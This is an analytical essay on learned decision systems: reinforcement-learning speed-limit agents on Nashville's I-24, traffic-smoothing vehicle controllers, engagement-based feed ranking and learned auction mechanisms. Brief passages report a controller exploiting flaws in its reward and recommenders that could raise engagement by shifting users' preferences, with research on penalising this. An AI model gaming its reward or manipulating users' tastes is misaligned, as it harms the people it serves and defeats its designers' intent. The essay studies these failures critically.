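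Eight agents trained on a simulation of seven miles of the highway. Merging traffic built up a queue in the first hour, and lighter traffic let it clear in the second. The engineers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though a driver who slows down also holds back the cars behind. This assumption probably affected what the agents learned, because if signs barely change the traffic, an agent earns most of its reward by describing the traffic accurately.

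Castro and Barbour (2025) write in the transportation department's own evaluation, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, that the system now learns from real-world data. However, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published runs a network that finished its training in the simulator, and it has no step for learning from real-world data.

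### Four fixed safeguards

The engineers did not trust the network to respect every rule of the road, so fixed code restricts or corrects its output.

- A limit may exceed the next one downstream by at most 10 mph, so drivers never meet a sharper drop. Increases can be any size.
- Limits must stay close to the actual traffic speed. If an agent picks 30 mph, or picks 70 on a crowded road, the code substitutes the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, within the other rules.
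- No sign may exceed the legal maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph on some stretches.
- A single sign may not show a higher limit than both its neighbours. In the sequence 30, 60, 50, the original code lowered the 60 to 30, while a later description has it lowered to 50.

Suppose traffic is crawling beyond the last of four gantries, and the one after that already shows 30 mph. The numbers below are invented.

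| Gantry, in the order drivers reach it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's choice without the safeguard | 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Highest limit the safeguard allows | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Limit posted | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Without the safeguard, drivers would face two drops of 20 mph in a row. The code works backwards from gantry 4, which shows 30, so gantry 3 can show at most 40, gantry 2 at most 50, and gantry 1 at most 60.

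The department required limits close to the traffic speed so that it could easily explain them to drivers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves, and the lost benefit could be large. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) modelled a 5.6 km stretch of the same road and estimated that optimal speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay there. On the Dutch A12, an algorithm based on the physics of traffic waves cleared nearly 80% of them when it was active. In the common-pool game, using a rule that people could understand reduced performance only slightly, but the loss may be much larger on this highway.

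### What the 98% figure measures

By April 2024, the agents had made about 10 million decisions affecting 8 million trips. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of the decisions reached the signs without correction. This figure measures the system's autonomy, not its effect on crashes or travel time.

It is also a generous measure of autonomy, partly because it covers only the 57 gantries with a 70 mph maximum. Across all 67, the figure was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound, mostly because the network repeatedly selected 70 mph where the legal maximum was lower. Quiet hours also raise the average, since an agent that posts 70 mph on an empty road needs no correction. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when the choice of limit matters more, the figure for the 57 gantries was 87%.

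Zhang and colleagues count the 10 mph rule as part of the agents' policy, because it removes forbidden options before an agent chooses. In the example above, all four signs would therefore count as unaltered, even though three differ from what the network would have chosen without the rule.

The team also found that sensor readings on the real road differed more from the simulator's readings than they did from one day to the next. They take the 98% as a sign that the agents cope with this mismatch, but it shows only that the agents rarely broke the rules.

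### Faster and more accurate warnings

A follow-up study gives better evidence that the agents do their immediate job well. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the agents with the hand-written rules that had previously controlled the signs. The rules ran in the background on the same sensor data while the agents controlled the signs.

The researchers reconstructed vehicle speeds on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using footage from 276 cameras along four miles of highway. A sign should have shown 30 mph whenever a car that had just passed it went on to drop below that speed before the next gantry. The agents' signs did so 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the old rules. False warnings were similarly rare, at 1.6% and 1.7% respectively.

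The agents also reacted to crashes and other unexpected slowdowns in under a minute on average, while the rules took just over two minutes. The control centre logged such events after about nine minutes, and some staff there began to treat unusual sign changes as an alarm.

The success rate depended heavily on the data used to grade the agents. It rose to 98% when the researchers used the same roadside radar that the agents rely on. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so some slowdowns are missing both from the data the agents use to choose limits and from the data used to grade them.

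### Whether crashes fell

In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues credit the signs with a 26% lower crash rate. They compared the year before the signs went live, in June 2023, with the year after. Crashes that happened when the nearest sign showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one in the earlier year, fell 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Crashes at other times rose 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The 26% appears to be the difference between these two changes. Total crashes were almost unchanged, at 42.0 a month before and 42.3 after.

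That gap measures the signs' effect only if crashes in slow traffic would otherwise have risen as fast as crashes in free-flowing traffic. Traffic grew by 6.6% and crashes rose on two nearby highways, which is some evidence that the signs helped. But the learned agents controlled the signs for less than four months of that year. The headline of USDOT's summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), still attributes a 14% reduction in crashes to the AI system.

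Castro and Barbour report each phase separately, so readers can see the results for the period when the agents set the speed limits. The table shows changes from the average for the same months in earlier years.

| | June–Sept 2023: signs only | Sept 2023–Feb 2024: hand-written rules in the AI system | March–Dec 2024: learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | −18% | −1% | −16% |
| Rear-end crashes | −17% | 0% | −23% |
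| Serious-injury crashes | −33% (6 to 4) | +21% (14 to 17) | +11% (27 to 30) |
| Westbound travel time | +3% | +2% | +7% |
| Eastbound travel time | −3% | under +1% | +3% |

Rear-end crashes, which the signs are meant to prevent, fell most under the learned agents. But total crashes had fallen slightly more in the first three months, before the AI system was in use, so the learning can't explain all of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian evaluation in which ordinary variable speed limits reduced rear-end collisions by 20%.

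The report also puts the cost of crashes $32 million (14%) higher in the agents' period and attributes the increase to serious injuries. Its own figures don't support this. There were three more serious-injury crashes, which add less than $4 million at $1.25 million each, and one fewer fatal crash, which saves $13.2 million.

Gu and Han (2025) provide the most careful comparison in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*. They used other Nashville highways to predict how many crashes would have happened without the signs over the two years to June 2025. Rear-end crashes were 14% below the prediction and minor-injury crashes were 10% below. Gu and Han also report 18% fewer serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 against a prediction of 29, and the percentage is right only if the true count was 24.

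Even the total number of crashes is uncertain. One of Gu and Han's tables shows crashes falling from 2,750 to 2,330 after the signs arrived, and another shows them rising from 2,970 to 3,046. They write that nobody has fully reconciled the state's crash databases. Castro and Barbour checked about five months of records against the cameras and found that the control centre had logged 56% of the crashes the cameras detected, and the police-based database had 45%.

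Even with better data, the agents' contribution would be unclear, because Gu and Han evaluated the signs as a whole, including lane-closure signals, and did not try to separate the effects of different algorithms. The department never switched the system off for comparison because it did not want to deprive drivers of a possible benefit. It could have alternated between the agents and the old rules from day to day, as Google did with its routing software. That would have kept the signs working throughout and isolated the effect of the learning agents.

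The two evaluations also disagree about how much the corridor's upgrades returned. Castro and Barbour estimate $4.98 per dollar spent, and Gu and Han estimate $1.13. Part of the difference comes from the time horizon and discount rate, but the evaluations also treat fatal crashes differently. One prevented fatal crash a year accounts for $13.2 million of Castro and Barbour's $29.8 million in annual crash savings, while Gu and Han leave fatal crashes out because there were too few to support a claim.

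### Longer trips and apparent compliance

An official told NewsChannel 5 that the project would not shorten the average trip but was meant to prevent the crashes that unexpectedly add half an hour. Gu and Han found that typical peak-hour delay per mile rose by about 10% eastbound and 41% westbound, towards Nashville. Congestion also started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted longer, which they think may reflect the signs' cautious settings.

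The signs may not be the main cause. Average westbound travel time at peak hours had already risen from 26.1 to 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs went live. It reached 32.5 minutes in the signs' first year and then fell to 31.4, while traffic kept growing. Castro and Barbour's baseline also includes 2021, when total delay on the road was less than half that of 2022, which probably makes the later years look worse by comparison.

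Gu and Han measured compliance at peak hours from September 2023 to April 2024, mostly before the agents took over. Average speeds in the slow lane almost always stayed close to the posted limit. Compliance was lowest in the fast lane, and westbound morning commuters complied less than people driving home in the afternoon.

High compliance doesn't show that the signs changed anyone's behaviour. Both the old rules and the agents are meant to post limits close to the speed of traffic, so a driver stuck at 25 mph under a 30 mph sign complies whether or not they have read it. A driver who follows an app's route advice, by contrast, has at least taken the recommended road. A better test would be whether drivers slow down before they reach the queue, while they can still choose their speed.

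Gu and Han recommend targeted police or automated enforcement, because commuters who learn that nobody enforces the limits may start ignoring them. Enforcement would also change the conditions the agents trained for. If far more than 5% of drivers obeyed, each sign would affect traffic more, and the engineers would need to check that the agents' choices still worked well.

CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports that by March 2025 the agents had made 70 million decisions affecting 55 million trips. The federal summary of July 2026 covers data only to the end of 2024, so it doesn't show whether the agents still set the limits.

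### A hundred cars on the same road

In November 2022, before the signs went live, another team used learned controllers to drive 100 vehicles on I-24, in what Zhang and colleagues describe as the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. The experiment aimed to reduce stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes, the next brakes harder and the slowdown travels backwards. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb the braking ahead and pass on a steadier speed. The drivers behind can't easily go faster than that car, so the method doesn't depend on them obeying a sign.

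*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, describes a controller for this road. It sets a car's acceleration using the car's speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and delayed data about traffic further on. Its reward penalises hard acceleration and the fuel burned by the car and the 24 vehicles behind it. The car could keep both penalties low by stopping, as the car on the ramp did, so the reward also penalises gaps that are too large or too small. Fixed code brakes hard if a collision could be less than six seconds away, and speeds the car up if the gap grows too wide.

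The team tested the controller in a simulator, behind a lead car that replayed real trips on I-24. With 4% of 200 vehicles under its control, miles per gallon across all traffic rose 20% on the trip with the most stop-and-go driving. When other cars could change lanes and fill the gaps, the gain fell to 15.4%, and 5% fewer vehicles got through. On the other five trips, with lane changes, the gain was between 6% and 9%.

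The 15.4% is a gain in distance per gallon, which means using 13.3% less fuel for the same distance, though Lichtlé and colleagues describe it as a reduction of over 15% in energy use. The researchers also chose settings for the simulated human drivers that make traffic waves grow at low speeds, so the controller had plenty of waves to reduce.

These savings all come from simulation, not from measurements on the road. Lichtlé and colleagues write that getting results with real vehicles is challenging and needs further field tests. In a simulator, they can replay the same trip with and without the controlled cars and attribute the whole difference to the controller. Each morning's traffic on I-24 happens only once, so a field test has to estimate what fuel use would have been without the controlled cars.

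## Feed ranking on social media

Social media companies can test their rules more easily than highway engineers, because they can show different feeds to different people on the same day. Participants write posts, and the mechanism determines how many people see them. The planner is a ranking system whose objective is mostly engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time that posts get.

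### From predictions to a score

According to Meta, which owns Facebook, the feed ranking system gathers the posts a person could see and uses thousands of signals, such as how often they comment on a friend's photos, to predict what they would do with each post. It combines the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by that score. Facebook uses over 100 prediction models. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the code X (formerly Twitter) released in January 2026 uses a single neural network to make these predictions. X lists likes, replies, reposts and clicks among the actions it predicts.

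These networks learn from records of past behaviour, so this is not strictly reinforcement learning. Trial and error happens when a company tests several versions of the ranking on live users and keeps the one that scores best.

A simplified score might be

score = P(like) + w × P(reply) + 0.2 × expected viewing time in minutes,

where P is a predicted probability and w is the weight on replies. The numbers below are invented.

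| | Holiday photo | Provocative opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Expected viewing time (minutes) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Score with w = 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Score with w = 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Score with w = 30 | 0.60 | 1.40 |

The order reverses once a reply counts for more than about 3.3 likes, even though the user and the posts are the same. Real weights can be far higher. When Twitter published part of its code in 2023, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relayed an early interpretation of the code in which one reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes.

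Small differences in score matter because few people look far down a feed. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated users with language models, which responded to 85% of ordinary posts in first place and 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. Real people may scroll further, but writers who want readers still have good reason to learn what the ranking rewards. When w is high, the owner of the holiday photo can reach more people by adding a question, and a publisher can do so by starting an argument.

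### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed ranking. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favour posts people were likely to discuss with friends and show less from publishers and businesses. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said research had found passive viewing worse for wellbeing than contact with other people, and that he expected users to spend less time on the site.

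Facebook also had a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people would eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Facebook measured success with a points system in which a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other.

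Hostile comments earned as many points as friendly ones. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, published a popular list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If only a tenth of those comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 48,000 likes, before multipliers. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint and warned of unhealthy effects on politics and news.

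Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

Outside data support part of this account. The Washington Post (2021) commissioned an analysis of Polish parties' official pages, which found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But of the two main parties, Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis is therefore better evidence that the incentive changed than that the parties responded to it.

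Facebook used comments as a proxy for meaningful contact. In the terms used for the traffic controllers, this proxy used the wrong concept. Publishers and political parties helped to find the flaw, whereas the traffic controller found the flaw in its reward by itself.

The change led users to find posts from close friends more meaningful, and it slowed the decline in comments. In 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to attract as people reshared them. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. But Zuckerberg would not extend the fix if it materially lowered the interaction score, so Facebook was judging the fix by the same proxy the fix was meant to correct. Facebook did cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages, from five to zero by October 2020.

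Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from 2021, argues that polarisation in the US began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where many people use it. This is a fair answer to those who blame Facebook for polarisation in general, but it mostly doesn't address the staff's narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded divisive posts.

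### What users say they want

Angry feeds could also reflect whom people choose to follow. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated this cause from the effect of ranking. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed (the chronological feed). The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

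| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking made feeds angrier than users' choice of accounts alone would have. Users liked the tweets it selected very slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so in politics, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

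These were reactions to single tweets on a single occasion. Testing whether a feed has a longer-lasting effect on people's views requires an experiment that changes what they see for weeks.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, polarisation on issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party) did not change significantly. Related experiments with Meta, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also left political attitudes unchanged.

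Switching to a chronological feed may not undo the influence an algorithm has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

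Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. For example, the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Turning the algorithm off for people who had been using it had almost no effect on their views (0.02). Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

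The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations, and people who started using it were more likely to follow conservative activists. Even in chronological order, their feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A feed can therefore change whom people follow without explicitly recommending any accounts, and people still follow the new accounts after the ranking is turned off.

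This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants had already been using the algorithm. But the evidence is thinner than the total sample suggests, because only about 1,200 of Gauthier and colleagues' participants began on the chronological feed. These users had chosen it over the default, so they may have reacted differently from others. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but acknowledge that traits such as a desire for control could still matter.

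### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how much participants saw of one kind of post. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension then moved these posts down the feed or, in a parallel experiment, added more of them.

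The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and some had their feeds changed for the last seven. Compared with people whose feeds were unchanged, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had as large an effect as moving 85 lower in the feed. These estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals that nearly reach zero.

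Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by 5 points and sadness by 4 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed. A survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. Engagement did not change significantly, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest commercial cost.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, with 9,386 desktop users, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two rankings moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down posts with insults and outrage. A third showed posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth showed posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and a fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

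Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues estimate that this equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the US. Part of the reduction came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party. All five rankings had estimated effects in the same direction, but only two were significant alone, the one that also moved down outrage and the one that added news.

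The rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2, but raised use of X by 0.32. Changing a ranking already tuned for engagement should reduce engagement, so the increase on X suggests that its own ranking could be improved even commercially. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when shown added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or support for political violence.

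### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform | Length | Change to the feed | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter | One survey | Engagement ranking instead of chronological | 0.17 SD worse after reading |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Algorithm off | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm on or off | No significant change |
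| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 10 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Up to 6 months | Five new rankings | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

A ten-day experiment found an effect that a three-month one did not, so duration doesn't explain much about why the results differ. What the researchers measured matters more. A reaction to a tweet someone has just read is easier to shift than a general feeling about millions of people, and views on a current event may be easier to shift than party loyalty. The type of change to the feed also matters. Both experiments that detected less hostility towards the other party targeted posts based on their content, while those that switched a whole algorithm on or off did not detect this reduction.

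The effects are also small and hard to detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need more than 20,000 people in each to reliably detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they surveyed people repeatedly and pooled the five rankings. But they tested ten main outcomes and received only 3,739 responses to the final survey, so the polarisation result needs replication.

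None of these experiments could capture what Facebook's staff described in 2018, because they changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else kept posting for the old ranking. Publishers and parties change what they produce only when a large part of their audience gets a new feed. This is a version of the problem Pappalardo and colleagues identify, that people in an experiment influence one another. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a whole platform adopts them, since writers would have a reason to be constructive. They may be right, but writers would also have a reason to learn which phrases a classifier labels as compassionate.

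### What engagement gets right

Engagement can reflect weak self-control, but people also spend their own time on a feed, and what they do there reveals preferences that they may not report in a survey, out of embarrassment or because they have never thought about them. Someone who says they want more foreign news but always scrolls past it gives the platform useful information. Engagement data also cover nearly every user and post, while few people answer surveys.

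The experiments give this view some support. Users in the Twitter study rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, and its only clear failure was on politics. Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained more untrustworthy content. When researchers replaced posts with ones they considered better for society, people reported a worse experience.

Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people value than others. Following an account is a fairly deliberate choice, whereas pausing on a shocking video may be a reflex, and a reply may be a complaint. Ranking by engagement works best when it counts actions that people would still endorse later.

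### Asking users instead

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that user had rated. This feed was more pleasant than the engagement feed, but not necessarily fairer. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and less angry and hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

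Many tweets had tied scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards a political out-group, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show how the method would work on a whole platform.

Platforms already use surveys to some extent. Meta asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict the answer for other posts. Those models could be wrong about the kinds of people who never respond. A post can also be worth one reader's time while harming somebody else.

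Surveys of wellbeing come closer to what people ultimately care about, but they would be hard to train on. Neither seven weeks of a different feed on X nor up to six months of the prosocial rankings had a detectable effect on wellbeing, so a planner rewarded for wellbeing would learn mostly from noise. A company could use a quicker signal that correlates with wellbeing, but that signal may become less reliable once posters have a reason to produce it. This happened after Facebook took roughly that approach in 2018, using interactions between people as the signal.

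### Scores that favour agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on opposing sides approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch, in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate them. It selects notes instead of ranking a feed. In simplified form, it fits the ratings with

approval = b + s × f,

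where f is the rater's position on the main divide, from −1 to 1, s is how far the note appeals to one side, and b is the approval that remains once the model has accounted for sides. The system infers f from how people rated other notes, without asking about their politics, and publishes notes with a high b.

Suppose 80 raters are on the left (f = 1) and 20 on the right (f = −1).

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Overall approval | b |
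|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.50 |
| Note 2 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 |

Note 1 would win a simple vote, but note 2 has the higher bridging score. Under bridging, the larger side can't win by numbers alone, which gives a political minority some of the protection that Democratic AI's majority votes lacked.

A bridging score can still get things wrong. Note 1 might accurately correct a falsehood that the right believes, but its low score would still keep it from being shown. A post that insults a small group outside the main divide might score well because both sides approve of it and the formula has no term for that group. People could also manipulate the score by building up rating histories that make them look like opponents and then approving the same note.

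Applying the idea to a whole feed is harder because most posts have few ratings from both sides. The prosocial ranking closest to this idea used a language model to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. It had no significant effect on polarisation by itself and reduced time spent on X. The ranking that lowered outrage did better, but it judged posts by their tone, not by whether both sides approved.

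Someone also has to decide whether less division is the right aim. The Washington Post reports that when Facebook employees discussed limiting the reach of extreme parties, one objected to treating legal parties as less worthy of distribution because of their ideology. Another agreed that the company shouldn't judge parties, but thought it should question which messages its ranking amplified. A party with a justified grievance may need to make people angry, and a ranking that lowers outrage will reduce the reach of that party as well as one that invents grievances.

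### Rankings that change what people want

All these methods treat preferences as fixed, but a system can also raise its score by making users easier to please. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of cooking posts and 40% of angry political posts, and each political post they see raises the second figure by one percentage point, up to 90%. A planner rewarded only for the next click shows cooking, which gets 50 clicks over 100 posts. A planner rewarded for total clicks over 100 posts shows only politics, which gets about 77. Showing politics gets fewer clicks at first but catches up after 21 posts, by which time the user has become more likely to click on political posts than on cooking posts.

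Training a ranking system to predict only a user's next action does not directly reward it for changing the user's tastes, though it may change them by accident. That incentive appears when a company uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks or months. The longer horizon makes the problem worse, even though planning further ahead usually helps and discourages clickbait that drives users away.

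Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter study, proposed penalising recommenders for shifting users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), written with Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They train a model on past interactions to predict, before deployment, how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare that prediction with a "safe" path, such as how preferences would develop without the recommender's interference, and penalise the recommender for the distance between the two. In the example, cooking becomes the better choice if the penalty exceeds about 0.55 clicks for each percentage point of change. In their simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

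The users in those experiments were also simulated. The method depends on predicting how real tastes would respond to a system that doesn't exist yet, which is the difficulty the Lucas critique describes. Someone also has to judge which changes in taste are acceptable, because a penalty on all change would discourage a recommender from introducing people to jazz as well as from getting them addicted to outrage.

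On existing platforms, even the safe path is hard to find, because years of ranking also influence the obvious candidate, which is how people's interests develop under a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that a ranking has already shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feed.

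## Auction and marketplace rules learned against strategic buyers and sellers

Buyers and sellers adapt to market rules to make money, much as publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's ranking to win attention. Some buyers and sellers now use their own learning algorithms to do this, but much of the research on learned auctions deals with the older problem of buyers who misstate what an item is worth to them.

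### How RegretNet learns an auction

There may be no practical way to compute the best rules exactly for most auctions of several items. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an explicit solution for items whose value can take only two levels. But it proves that exact optimisation becomes intractable as the number of levels grows, even with a single buyer or only two items.

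RegretNet, which Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, uses two neural networks to search for a good auction. Both receive every bidder's bids for every item. The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, and the probability that the seller keeps it. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that share of what their allocation is worth according to their own bids. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than the allocation is worth to them.

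The networks train on 640,000 sets of valuations, drawn from a distribution that the seller must know in advance. The program calculates revenue as if everybody bids honestly, which makes sense only if honesty pays. So it also calculates each bidder's regret, the most they could gain by lying while the others stay honest. If uᵢ(b) is bidder i's value for what they receive minus what they pay when they bid b, then

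regretᵢ = mean of [(highest uᵢ(b) over all bids b) − uᵢ(honest bid)].

The objective is average revenue, subject to the constraint that regretᵢ = 0 for every bidder.

An auction of one item to two bidders, whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shows why the constraint matters. If the winner pays their own bid and both bid honestly, the seller earns 0.667 on average, but each bidder's average regret is 0.167 because the winner could have paid less by bidding just above the loser's bid. In equilibrium both bid half their value, and the seller earns 0.333 on average, half of what a planner that ignored regret would expect.

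RegretNet enforces the constraint with a growing penalty. Training minimises

−revenue + Σ λᵢ · regretᵢ + (ρ/2) · (Σ regretᵢ)².

For each batch of 128 sets of valuations, an inner loop takes 25 steps to find a more profitable lie for each bidder. An outer loop then adjusts both networks. After every 100 batches, λᵢ rises by ρ times the remaining regret, which increases the penalty in the planner's objective until lying no longer benefits the bidder. This resembles two-level learning, but the inner loop improves hypothetical lies instead of training participants. The program can calculate directly how each change to the networks affects revenue and regret, so the method is not RL.

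### Solved and unsolved cases

Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on five problems with one buyer, two items and a known solution. In the simplest, the buyer's value for each item is evenly spread between 0 and 1. The best rule offers either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.86, and earns 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554 and learned nearly the same allocation. In all five cases its revenue was within about 1% of the optimum, and its measured regret was below 0.001. Because 0.550 is the most an honest auction can earn in the simplest case, the extra 0.004 must come from the small regret that remained.

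RegretNet was also tested on problems without a known solution. With two bidders, two items and values between 0 and 1, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from earlier computer searches. Training took under 13 hours for five bidders and ten items, while an older exact method took 69 hours for two bidders and three items, even with each value rounded to one of five levels.

Dütting and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that such a small regret could explain the gain from 0.862 to 0.878, and later work supports them. Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) built *GemNet*, a learned auction in which bidders gain nothing at all by lying. It offers each bidder a menu of items and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids, and gives them whichever option is best according to their own bid. Lying can't change a bidder's own menu, so it can't get them a better option. Two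 bidders may choose the same item, so after training a separate program adjusts the menus until the bidders' choices no longer conflict. GemNet earns 0.876 in the same case, so nearly all of RegretNet's improvement was achievable with honest bidding.

### Why low measured regret is weaker than proof

Some RegretNet results hold up less well. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) calculates a ceiling on the revenue of any auction in which bidders can never gain by lying. The method assigns a weight to each condition that this requirement imposes. Any consistent set of weights gives a valid ceiling, and a neural network searches for the set that gives the lowest. With two bidders and two items, the ceiling is 0.892, so GemNet is within 1.8% of the best possible revenue. The version of RegretNet tested in the paper earned 0.908, which is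 above the ceiling, so bidders must sometimes be able to gain by lying in it.

The measured regret of that version was only 0.001, although its revenue was 0.016 above the ceiling. Regret measures only how much a bidder gains by lying, and the seller can lose much more than that. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and, by bidding honestly, gets it for 9 and gains 1. If they claim a value of 6 instead, they get a 25% chance of the item, which is worth 2.5 to them, for an average payment of 1.4, so they gain 1.1. The regret is 0.1, but the seller's average revenue falls by 7.6, from 9 to 1.4.

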